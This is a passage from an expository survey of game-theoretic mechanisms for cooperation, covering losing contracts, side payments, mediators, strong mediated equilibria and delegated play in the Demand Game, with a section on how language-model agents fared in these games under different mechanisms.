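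Liu and colleagues also compared their algorithm with four standard learning algorithms, which converged on mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, a game with one good and one bad equilibrium, the standard algorithms converged on the bad one while the new algorithm found the good one. In random games with many players, the standard algorithms' results became more vulnerable to deviations by pairs as the number of players grew. Computing the new equilibrium is NP-hard in large games, even if only single players can deviate, but the paper's algorithm is practical when the players' interactions form a sparse, tree-like network.

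### Adding actions to protect an equilibrium

A designer may also be able to change the game. Geffner and Tennenholtz give the pirates a third action, Betray. If one pirate defects and another betrays, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. If two betray, they kill each other and the remaining pirate gets all the coins. Two pirates who plan to defect together now have reason to fear each other, since either can get 300 coins instead of 150 by betraying the other.

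This makes full cooperation "semi-strong". In a semi-strong equilibrium, a coalition may be able to deviate in a way that benefits all its members, but then at least one member would gain by changing their own action again. This condition is a one-step version of coalition-proofness.

Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can do this for any Nash equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs. If the equilibrium involves no randomizing, the designer only needs to give each player one extra action, which is to report. A sole reporter gets more than the game's highest payoff if somebody else has deviated, and less than its lowest if nobody has. A deviator who is reported also gets less than the lowest payoff. In the three-player game with (1,1,5) as the chosen equilibrium, suppose Players 1 and 2 agree to move to B. Player 1 can then report instead and get 6, leaving Player 2 with −1. Randomized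 equilibria are harder to protect because an unusual action may be due to chance. For these, the designer lets players bet on what the others will do, with carefully chosen stakes.

The protection works only against coalitions whose members can't trust one another. The new actions leave the original table unchanged, so if Players 1 and 2 can bind themselves not to report, they still get 2 each at B. The equilibrium is therefore semi-strong rather than strong. Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest that a designer could bluff about the extra actions, since nobody uses them in equilibrium, but a pair that saw through the bluff could deviate safely.

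They also prove that, in games where players have no private information, the chosen equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium of the extended game. But the new actions can eliminate a better equilibrium of the original game. Suppose two players can coordinate on A for (5,5) or on B for (4,4), and the designer protects B. Coordinating on A is then no longer an equilibrium, because either player could report the other and get 6. If the players would otherwise have coordinated on A, the designer has made both of them worse off.

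In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the method can't produce cooperation because it has to start from a Nash equilibrium, and the only one is mutual defection. Cooperation is stable only if something changes what a suspect gets by defecting, such as a penalty agreed in advance, or if a mediator acts on the suspects' behalf.

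## Prisoner's Dilemma with contracts signed before play

The two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma would both cooperate if defecting cost them enough. Fligler proposes that they raise the cost themselves with a "losing contract", in which each signer agrees to give up part of their own payoff if they defect. Nobody else receives what the defector gives up. Suppose the suspects agree, before the police question them, that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. The payoffs become:

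| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 10, 10 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each suspect now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (10 instead of 5) or defects (1 instead of 0), so mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. Each gets 10 instead of the baseline 6, and neither serves the extra years.

In general, player i's penalty r_i must exceed the most that player could ever gain by defecting:

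r_i > max [ u_i(defect, s_{−i}) − u_i(cooperate, s_{−i}) ],

where the maximum runs over everything the other players might do. A suspect gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 5 by defecting against a defector, so the penalty has to be more than 5. Fligler adds a margin of one unit, which makes 6. A larger margin would not change the outcome, since nobody pays the penalty in equilibrium.

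A smaller penalty can leave both suspects worse off. With a penalty of 3, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because a suspect who alone switches to cooperating drops from 3 to 1. Mutual defection gives each suspect 3, half the baseline. A penalty of 3 is safe for one suspect only if the other's penalty is above 5. The other will then certainly cooperate, and the first will too, since cooperating gives 10 and defecting gives 8.

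### Deterring groups

With three or more players, a penalty that deters each player from defecting alone may not deter two of them from defecting together. Fligler gives a three-player game in which everyone gets 8 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 3 and the others get 10 each. Two defectors get 11 each and leave the third player with 1. If all three defect, each gets 2. A player never gains more than 1 by switching to defection, so the rule sets the penalty at 2. Full cooperation is then the only Nash equilibrium, but two players who defect together still get 9 each after the penalty, more than the 8 they get under full cooperation.

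Fligler therefore defines the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma narrowly. Whatever the other players choose, any two players must face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The game above does not meet this definition, because when the third player cooperates, the other two do better by both defecting (11) than by both cooperating (8). If players can choose among several levels of cooperation, each pair of neighbouring levels must form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The penalty for a given level is then the sum of the largest possible gains from each step down to it, plus a margin that grows with each step.

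In a game that passes the test, the contract makes full cooperation the unique strong Nash equilibrium. It is unique because cooperating is every player's best choice whatever the others do. To see why it is strong, note first that the definition implies that a player always gains when somebody else switches to cooperating. Now suppose a coalition departs from full cooperation:

- If only one member defects, the penalty costs that member more than defecting gains, and the other members lose because one player fewer is cooperating.
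- If two or more defect, any two of them would do better by cooperating together, even before penalties, and better still if the remaining defectors joined them. So every defector ends up with less than under full cooperation, and so does any member who kept cooperating.

Every member of the coalition loses, so payments within it can't make the deviation worthwhile, and the equilibrium is sum-strong as well.

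Fligler's definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma is sufficient for this result but not necessary. In the three-player public-good game, two players gain by contributing together only if r, the amount each unit in the common pot pays every player, is more than 0.5. At r = 0.4 the game does not meet the definition, but a losing contract still works. A player gains 6 by keeping the 10 units instead of contributing them, whatever the others do, so a penalty of 7 for keeping them removes the incentive. A lone keeper then gets 11 instead of 12, and two keepers get 7 each.

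### Who signs

If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a signature changes nothing when somebody else refuses. Fligler is therefore not quite right to argue that signing is strictly dominant, meaning better than refusing whatever the others do. The table shows what a suspect gets under this rule and under the alternative, in which the contract binds each signer whether or not the other signs.

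| | Other suspect signs | Other suspect refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Binds only if both sign: sign | 10 | 6 |
| Binds only if both sign: refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Binds each signer: sign | 10 | 1 |
| Binds each signer: refuse | 11 | 6 |

Under the first rule, signing is only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, though not a strong one, because both suspects would gain by signing together. Fligler's stronger claim depends on a special definition of dominance, which compares the equilibria of the game with the contract in force to those of the game without it. This comparison assumes that everyone else has signed.

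Under the second rule, the contract binds each signer separately, so signing and refusing have the same payoffs as cooperating and defecting in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, and refusing is strictly dominant. When the contract takes effect only if everyone signs, any player can keep the group at the baseline by refusing, so nobody has to accept a contract that would leave them worse off.

A veto also gives each player a reason to hold out if the others might then sign a smaller contract. Suppose r = 0.6 in the public-good game. If all three players contribute, each gets 18. If one refuses to sign, the other two can still sign a contract between themselves and get 12 each, more than the baseline of 10, while the one who refused gets 22. So requiring everyone to sign works only if the players can commit to having no contract when one of them refuses. Under Fligler's definition of the dilemma,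 any two remaining players would gain by cooperating, which makes that commitment harder to believe.

Signing is also risky for a player who may later be unable to cooperate, perhaps because of a budget cut or a new regulation. Fligler therefore reduces penalties so that they never take anyone below the original equilibrium payoff. A second rule protects a player who cooperates more than everyone else by automatically lowering that player's choice to match the next most cooperative one. In the suspects' game, the two rules together give each suspect 10 if both cooperate and 6 in every other case. Nobody can fall below the baseline, but mutual defection is an equilibrium again because a suspect who switches to cooperating alone gains nothing.

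### Paying the other player

A contract can also transfer value instead of destroying it. In the compensation mechanism, which Hal Varian proposed in 1994, each player promises to pay the other for cooperating. If each suspect promises 6, a lone cooperator gets 7 and a lone defector gets 5. Cooperating is then dominant, and when both cooperate, the two payments cancel out.

But each player chooses their own promise and wants it to be small. If Player 2 has promised 6, Player 1 needs to promise only a little over 1 to make cooperation Player 2's best reply. If Player 1 promises 1.5, mutual cooperation leaves them with 14.5 and Player 2 with only 5.5, less than the baseline. Fligler uses a different table to make the same objection, that a player may have to give up so much to secure cooperation that the contract isn't worth signing.

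Each suspect should therefore promise less than 6. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, give the conditions under which promises support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where every player's plan is a best reply at each stage, including after unexpected offers. Each suspect's promise must be between 1 and 5. Even with promises inside that range, mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the game that follows, so the suspects still have to trust each other to cooperate.

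A contract can also make defectors pay a fine to the other players. This leaves the payoffs from full cooperation unchanged, but it can let a coalition profit from a defection. In another of Fligler's three-player examples, full cooperation pays (7, 7, 11), and if only Player 1 defects, the payoffs are (16, 5, 3). A fine of 10, split equally between the other two, exceeds Player 1's gain of 9 and changes the payoffs from this defection to (6, 10, 8). Player 2 can then offer Player 1 a payment of 2 to defect, leaving each of them with 8 instead of 7. If the contract destroyed the 10 instead, Players 1 and 2 would have a total of 11 after the defection, compared with 14 if everyone cooperated.

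### How side contracts can do harm

When players are free to make any binding promise they like, the result can be worse than having no contracts. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, proved that promises of payment before play don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a lopsided version of Chicken:

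| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest when Player 1 swerves and Player 2 goes straight. This outcome is an equilibrium with payoffs of (1, 2). But suppose Player 1 promises to pay 20 to Player 2 if it occurs, which changes those payoffs to (−19, 22). Player 1 now prefers to go straight whatever Player 2 does, since even a crash would lose it only 10. Player 2 therefore has to swerve. Player 1 never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, while Player 2 gets 0 instead of 2.

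Player 1's promise is nominally a gift to Player 2, but it works as a threat. If the baseline is (1,2), the result violates the Pareto constraint, and Player 2 can't prevent it because the promise binds without Player 2's consent. When every player can make such promises, each has a reason to reshape the game in their own favour. Some of the games Jackson and Wilkie analyse have an efficient equilibrium without side payments but only inefficient ones with them.

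Even a payment that raises the total can leave somebody below the baseline. Geffner and colleagues give this example:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose A. Player 1 could pay Player 2 so that both choose B, which gives a total payoff of 7. If Player 1 chooses B, Player 2 gets −2 by choosing A, so a payment of just over 1 is enough to make B the better reply. Player 1 has no reason to pay more, so Player 2 ends up about 2 below the baseline.

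### Promises in small steps

One remedy is to let any player cancel all the promises before play begins. In the last example, Player 1 promises to pay 6 if both choose B, which makes the payoffs there (4,3). Both players accept this promise and choose B. If Player 1 doesn't make it, they cancel everything and choose A. This veto resembles the requirement that everyone sign a losing contract. But Geffner and colleagues consider the veto unrealistic because it lets players cancel one another's binding promises.

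Their own protocol achieves nearly the same results without the veto. In each round, a player may promise to pay only a small, capped amount for each outcome, either to another player or to nobody. Everyone sees the promises and votes on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far. With a cap of 1, Player 1 promises Player 2 an additional 1 in each of six rounds if both choose B, which gradually moves the payoffs for that outcome from (10, −3) to (4, 3). If either player deviates from this plan, the other votes to stop and both choose A, for 0 each. One round of promises can't give a player reason to abandon A alone, because doing so loses 2, which is more than the cap.

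Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game and any "non-degenerate" equilibrium, roughly one that shifts only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. For every division of the highest possible total payoff that gives each player more than they get in that equilibrium, there is a cap at which the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces the division. If players can only destroy their own payoffs and can't pay each other, they can still reach any outcome that gives everyone more than the original equilibrium.

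Without the condition on the equilibrium, a contract can leave a player worse off than at the status quo. In one example, both players get 5 at the status quo, but either could switch alone and still get 5. Player 1 can break this tie with a tiny promise and force an outcome worth 9 to Player 1 and 2 to Player 2.

The protocol also depends on punishments that both players may want to abandon. Suppose Player 1 votes to stop after four rounds, when choosing B together is worth (6,1). The plan then requires both to choose A and get 0. But choosing B is also an equilibrium by then, and both players prefer it. If they can talk, they will probably choose B, and Player 1 will be 2 better off for stopping early. The result holds only against deviations by one player at a time, so it is weaker than Fligler's result for losing contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the protocol has to keep mutual defection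 as an equilibrium to use as a punishment, whereas a losing contract with a penalty of 6 eliminates that equilibrium.

Geffner and colleagues also acknowledge that bad equilibria may remain, and that players may disagree about how to divide the gain. They suggest a default such as equal shares. Having players take turns can also limit the damage from side contracts. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that, in two-player games, alternating offers preserve more efficient equilibria than the simultaneous offers that Jackson and Wilkie studied.

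### Payments that never fall due

Player 1's promise of 20 in Chicken and the suspects' agreement to six extra years both work without ever being carried out. Dubey and Sahi (2024), in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, distrust such arrangements. They point out that a contract specifying payments at outcomes that never occur can turn any combination of actions into an equilibrium, by making anyone who alone departs from it pay a large sum. They look for transfers that create a new equilibrium satisfying the Pareto constraint, with a status quo equilibrium as the baseline.

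They call such payments threats and allow only "transparent" contracts, in which every payment is attached to an outcome that sometimes occurs in equilibrium. They argue that players believe in payments they have seen a court enforce.

Transparency rules out the harmful promise in Chicken, but if it were applied to penalties, it would also rule out losing contracts. It also makes reliable cooperation impossible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the suspects always cooperate, a transparent contract can only redistribute their combined 20 points, but each would need at least 11 to have no reason to defect.

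Transparent payments are more useful when a one-sided outcome has a high total payoff. Suppose a lone defector gets 10 and the lone cooperator 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2. Player 1 agrees to pay 4 to Player 2 whenever Player 1 alone defects. Player 1 defecting and Player 2 cooperating is then an equilibrium with payoffs of (6,4), which are both better than the status quo of 2.

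Dubey and Sahi calculate the largest gain in total payoff that a payment of this type can produce in any symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, but part of their result is wrong. For the suspects' payoffs, their formula has Player 1 pay 8 after defecting alone, which raises the expected total from 12 to 14.5. Both suspects randomize in the resulting equilibrium, and Player 2 expects 9.75. Player 1 expects only 4.75, which is below the status quo of 6 and so violates Dubey and Sahi's own condition. No payment of this type that meets the condition raises the suspects' total.

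Their more surprising finding, that both players can benefit if mutual defection becomes less rewarding, still holds. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 1.1 instead of 6, and Player 1 agrees to pay 1 after defecting alone. In one resulting equilibrium, Player 2 always cooperates and Player 1 cooperates 47% of the time. Player 1's expected payoff is 10 and Player 2's is 5.8. If a fair coin assigns the roles, each player's expected payoff before the toss is 7.9, more than the 6 each got when mutual defection was more rewarding.

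### Laboratory experiments

Two experiments tested whether people use promises of payment to cooperate. James Andreoni and Hal Varian published the first in 1999. In their game, mutual cooperation paid (6,7) and mutual defection paid (3,4). A lone defector got 9 or 11, depending on the player, and a lone cooperator got nothing. In theory, Player 1 should promise 4 or 5 and Player 2 should promise 3 or 4. With the higher promises, cooperating is dominant, and even a lone cooperator gets more than they would from mutual defection. Charness and colleagues report that allowing promises raised the cooperation rate in this experiment from 26% to 50%.

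Charness and colleagues then ran a harder test with three games. In these games, mutual defection remains a second equilibrium even when players make the promises that theory predicts. The researchers ran nine sessions of 16 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. For each game, two sessions allowed promises and one did not. Participants played 25 rounds within separate groups of four, so that each session produced several independent observations. Players cooperated between 43% and 68% of the time with promises, depending on the game, and between 11% and 18% of the time without them.

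In the first of these games, mutual cooperation paid (40,52) and mutual defection paid (28,24). If Player 1 promised 12 and Player 2 promised 16, mutual cooperation paid (44,48). Cooperating was still a risk, because a player who cooperated alone got less than from mutual defection: 24 as Player 1 or 20 as Player 2. People cooperated most often when the two promises were equal. They also cooperated more when the promises narrowed the gap between the players' payoffs than when they widened it. This suggests that people consider how a contract divides the gain as well as whether cooperating is an equilibrium.

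The experiments are good evidence that simple promises help, although many people still defected. They don't test losing contracts or promises made in small steps. Charness and colleagues warn that competing firms could use the same method to collude. A contract that leaves both firms better off may leave their customers worse off, because the Pareto constraint protects only the participants.

### Enforcement

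Enforcing a promise to pay requires a court or an escrow account like those used in house sales. The court has to establish what happened and transfer the money, and the person owed the money has a strong incentive to claim it. Promises made in small steps also require a public record of each round and a rule that a single vote ends the process.

A losing contract is harder to enforce because the court must know who defected, and often it can't tell. Dubey and Sahi assume that courts see only outcomes, because different people's misconduct can lead to the same bad result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a confession identifies the defector, but if three people secretly pay into a pot and the court sees only the total, it doesn't know whom to penalize. If a player can't pay the penalty, Fligler suggests treating it as a debt.

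Fligler adds that an outside agent must collect what the defector forfeits, or ensure that it is destroyed, so that no other player keeps it. But after a defection, no player benefits from the destruction. Suppose the suspects can pay each other and the victim of a defection can waive the penalty. A suspect who defects alone can offer the victim 0.5 to waive it. The victim accepts because 1.5 is better than 1, and the defector keeps 10.5, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. The penalty therefore deters defection only if the players can't agree to waive it.

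## Games played through a mediator

A penalty doesn't deter anyone if the players can agree to waive it afterwards. A mediator avoids this problem by making moves for the players. It announces in advance how it will act for each possible group of players who delegate their moves to it, and each player then chooses whether to delegate.

Suppose a mediator offers to choose the two suspects' moves on these terms: if both accept, it cooperates for both, and if only one accepts, it defects for that one.

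| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 10, 10 | 1, 11 | 1, 11 |
| Player 1 defects | 11, 1 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Player 1 delegates | 11, 1 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 |

A suspect who delegates never gets less than the baseline of 6. Delegating is always better than cooperating directly and never worse than defecting. When the other suspect also delegates, delegating yields 10, while defecting yields 6.

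Both suspects delegating to the mediator is a strong Nash equilibrium. A suspect who leaves the mediator alone gets at most 6 instead of 10, and no outcome gives both suspects more than 10. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, because a suspect who switches to the mediator alone still gets 6, but it isn't strong, because both would gain by switching together. The incentives are the same as under a contract that binds only if both sign, except that no court has to find out who defected.

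The same plan works in the three-player public-good game at r = 0.5, where a rule against pushing anyone below the baseline failed. The mediator contributes for all three players if they all delegate. If anyone refuses, it contributes nothing, and those who delegated keep their money. Full contribution pays each player 15, while a lone refuser gets at most 10. Two refusers get 20 between them whatever they do, but would get 30 by delegating, so they can't both gain by refusing. The three players can't all gain by leaving together, because no outcome gives everyone more than 15.

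Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that a mediator can make any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium does stable against individual deviations. Whenever somebody refuses to delegate, the mediator plays that equilibrium for everyone who did delegate, so a lone refuser can't do better than their equilibrium payoff.

### Strong mediated equilibrium

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, study mediators that also deter deviations by coalitions. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, give the simplest version of the definition. The mediator fixes a probability distribution ψ_T over the joint actions of each group T of players. Each player then either chooses an ordinary action or delegates. If T is the set of players who delegate, the mediator draws their actions from ψ_T.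 The outcome when everyone delegates is a strong mediated equilibrium if universal delegation is a strong Nash equilibrium of this new game, and a k-strong mediated equilibrium if that holds against coalitions of up to k players.

The main theorem, stated in Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), covers symmetric games, in which players have the same actions and are interchangeable. If k! (the product of the numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of players n, the game has a k-strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. Every symmetric two-player game therefore has a strong mediated equilibrium with that payoff. Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could protect an optimal outcome against any group of up to five members, as long as the game treats all members alike. If k! doesn't divide n, such an equilibrium may or may not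 exist. Another result covers coalitions of every size in symmetric games whose core isn't empty.

One proof of the main theorem starts with the mediator choosing a joint action with the highest total payoff V and assigning the roles in it at random, so that each of the n players has an expected payoff of V/n. In an example from Davis and colleagues, with numbers added, ten computing jobs share two machines. The slow machine always delays a job by 1.1. The fast one causes no delay unless all ten jobs use it, and then each waits 1. The fast machine is better for each job whatever the others do, so without a mediator all ten use it and each waits 1. The mediator sends one job, chosen at random, to the slow machine, which cuts the expected wait to 0.11. If any job does not delegate, the mediator puts all the others on the fast machine, and that job waits at least 1.

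This arrangement satisfies the Pareto constraint on average but not every time, since the job that loses the draw waits 1.1 instead of 1. That job can't withdraw afterward because the mediator already controls its move.

The second step is to show that the mediator can always punish players who refuse to delegate. Suppose j players refuse. The mediator needs to hold their combined payoff to at most jV/n, so that they can't all get more than their shares. If it couldn't, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem the j players would have a joint plan that guaranteed them more than jV/n whatever the others did. But if j divides n, all the players could split into groups of size j, and every group could follow that plan at once. The groups' payoffs would then add up to more than V, which is impossible.

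The argument requires n to be divisible by every number from 1 to k. This is true whenever k! divides n, but also in some other cases. For example, 12 players are enough for k = 4, although 4! is 24.

The condition fails for three players and coalitions of two, and the following game has no 2-strong mediated equilibrium. Three pirates each write down one of 100 passwords and a number of coins. If exactly two passwords match and those two pirates ask for no more than 300 coins in total, they each get the number they wrote down. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Whatever the mediator arranges when all three delegate, some two pirates expect at most 200 coins between them. Those two can leave the mediator, agree on a random password and divide the 300 coins so that both gain. The mediator, playing for the third pirate, can stop them only by guessing the password, which has a 1 in 100 chance of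 success.

Mediators are also less effective when players differ, because swapping roles no longer gives everyone the same prospects. Davis and colleagues find that with two jobs of different sizes and delays proportional to load, the best mediated equilibrium can cost about 21% more than the optimum. With other delay functions, a mediator sometimes can't improve on the best Nash equilibrium.

### What the mediator must see and control

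Strong Nash equilibrium holds outsiders' choices fixed while a coalition deviates, but a mediator can change those choices in response. In Geffner and Tennenholtz's pirate game, two pirates can defect together and overpower a third who cooperates. A mediator can cooperate for all three if they all delegate to it, and otherwise defect for those who do. If two pirates leave and defect, the mediator defects for the third, and the two get 100 each, the same as if they had stayed. Full cooperation therefore becomes a strong equilibrium, even though 2! doesn't divide 3.

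Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, connect this to Aumann's acceptable payoffs. In a repeated game, outsiders punish a coalition in later rounds, but a mediator can punish it within a single round.

A mediator can respond to a deviation only with the moves of the players who still use it. In an example from Peleg and Procaccia, five voters elect the candidate with the most votes. Candidate *a* wins with two votes because the other three voters, who all rank *a* last, each back a different candidate. If those three switch to candidate *b*, the mediator can't reverse the result, however it votes for the remaining two. A mediator also can't help a bystander whose payoff depends on two other people's choices and who has no move to hand over.

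A mediator's power also depends on what it can see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it needs to know only who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* also considers mediators that see everyone's actions before choosing, as a network router might. Such a mediator would solve the password game. If two pirates didn't delegate, it could copy their password for the third, so that all three matched and nobody got anything. If all three delegated, it could pick two at random to receive 150 each, giving each pirate an expected 100. *Routing Mediators*, also by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, shows that suitably informed mediators can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against coalitions in a broad class of games.

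However, the informed mediator must move last, which is a considerable advantage to assume. With any mediator, players must also delegate their moves irrevocably, and the mediator must be able to commit to punishments it may later prefer not to carry out.

### Punishing refusers at the delegators' expense

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator's punishment for refusing to delegate is also the safest move for the player who delegated, but this isn't true in general. In Chicken, a mediator could swerve for both drivers if both delegate, giving each 3, and dare for a driver who delegates alone. A driver who refuses can then get at most 1, by swerving, so both drivers should delegate. But if one driver refuses and dares anyway, the cars crash and both drivers get −9, whereas the driver who delegated could have got 1 by swerving.

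McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose a mediator that doesn't punish. Each player submits an action and chooses whether to delegate. Let s be the submitted actions and D the set of players who delegated. The mediator leaves everyone else's action alone and picks new actions s' for D that

maximize Σ_{i∈D} u_i(s′), subject to u_i(s′) ≥ u_i(s) for every i in D.

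The mediator follows a Pareto constraint that takes the submitted actions as its baseline and protects only the players who delegate. If both suspects submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator raises their payoffs from (6,6) to (10,10). If only one of them delegates, the payoffs stay at (6,6). McAleer and colleagues prove that in two-player games delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly.

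With more players, a player can gain by not delegating, just as one can by refusing to sign a contract. In the public-good game at r = 0.6, suppose everyone submits "keep" but one player doesn't delegate. The mediator still contributes for the other two, so the holdout gets 22 instead of 18. A mediator that punished refusers would contribute nothing for the other two, leaving the holdout with 10. The Pareto mediator can't make that threat because it always does the best it can for those who delegate.

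McAleer and colleagues nevertheless found that their Pareto mediator worked better than a punishing one with learning agents, which start by trying actions at random. A punishing mediator does well only once everyone delegates, and until then it hurts nearly everyone. In games with random payoffs, the two mediators did about equally well with two players and two actions, but the punishing one fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew. In games with many actions, few agents delegated to it. In a simulated environment where two agents eat apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, the agents always delegated to the Pareto mediator and earned much more than with the punishing one. When the Pareto mediator had the wrong payoffs, agents stopped delegating, and results fell to roughly what they were without it.

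These results mostly concern average or total payoffs, which can rise while some agents end up worse off. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trains the mediator alongside the agents. The mediator's reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents who commit to it, and agents can leave at regular intervals.

### Tests with language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators with other mechanisms on six language-model agents from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-good game with r = 0.5, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other's price. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and ran every combination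 of models three times.

In the mediator and contract treatments, the models wrote proposals, voted on them, and then played under the winning proposal. The contracts moved payoffs between players depending on their actions. In the repeated game, each model saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the reputation treatments, models changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record.

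The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models become more common.

| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
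| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time overall, but only about 20% of the time in the public-good game. It was the only model whose average fell below the baseline in the mixed population, at −0.13. With a mediator it averaged 0.24, and no model averaged below the baseline under any of the mechanisms. These averages cover all four games, so they don't rule out losses in individual matches.

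Contracts produced the highest average payoff, but the payoffs were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than a player gets when everyone cooperates, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

The mediators fell short mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them. Delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposals in the two simpler games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, but under a smaller share in the other two. The perfect score after selection comes from a population in which unreliable delegators have become rare, so it is a poor guide to how a mediator would do among unselected agents. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism tested.

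### Does a trusted mediator assume the problem away?

The suspects' problem is that neither can commit to staying silent. A mediator who makes their moves for them and reliably follows a plan provides that commitment, so one could fairly object that the assumptions already include the solution.

The objection is partly right. A mediator needs less power than a court, since Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz define it as unable to prohibit actions, collect fines or force anyone to take part. Assuming a mediator also doesn't make every desirable outcome stable, as the password game and the five voters show. But the mediator has to be honest. Once both suspects have delegated, one could offer it 0.5 to defect on that suspect's behalf, which would leave the briber with 10.5 and the other suspect with 1.

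Players can't replace the mediator just by talking among themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is each suspect's best choice whatever the suspects say to each other. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) shows that, if the result has to withstand coalitions, conversation can't always replace even a mediator that only exchanges messages with the players.

Assuming a mediator is most reasonable where players already act through a common intermediary, such as a broker, a booking platform or a router. If the intermediary is software, players may be able to inspect its program before delegating, but they still have to trust that the same program will run. Players without an intermediary could each submit a program that takes the others' programs as input, but then every player has to be sure that those programs are the ones that will act.

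## The Demand Game played by delegates

Each player can appoint their own delegate instead of sharing one mediator, and can give that delegate instructions that depend on the other players' instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer study delegates who understand the game better than the players who appoint them. The players can't predict what their delegates will do, so the baseline is an outcome that nobody knows in advance.

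The main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, border a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. If both raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If only one raises an army, it invades the other. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia: armed, demands | Bobbesia: armed, refrains | Bobbesia: unarmed, demands | Bobbesia: unarmed, refrains |
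|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: armed, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: armed, refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: unarmed, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland: unarmed, refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

(In the 2021 conference paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer set the payoffs from war at −5 each. The argument is the same.)

Whatever the other country does, either armed action is better than either unarmed one, so each country arms. The remaining two-by-two game is a version of Chicken. In two of its equilibria, one country demands the desert and the other refrains. In a third, each demands it with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country has an expected payoff of 0.75. There is no generally accepted theory of which equilibrium skilled players would choose, or whether they would reach one at all.

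The two parliaments therefore leave the decision to expert commissions, led by Alice and Bob. Even experts may fail to coordinate, and then there is a war. If the parliaments could estimate how likely each outcome was, they could agree on a lottery over the peaceful outcomes that gave both countries more on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments can't or won't do this.

### The new instructions

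The parliaments can still help themselves by changing what they tell the commissions. Both forbid their commission to raise an army. They also tell it to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country, although its true value is 1 to each. A parliament could do this by cutting the commission's pay after such a clash as much as it would have done after a war. Alice and Bob then face these payoffs:

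| | Bob demands | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are the same as those of the armed game. Alice and Bob face the same problem under different names, so they should presumably make the same choices. The next table compares what the countries really get.

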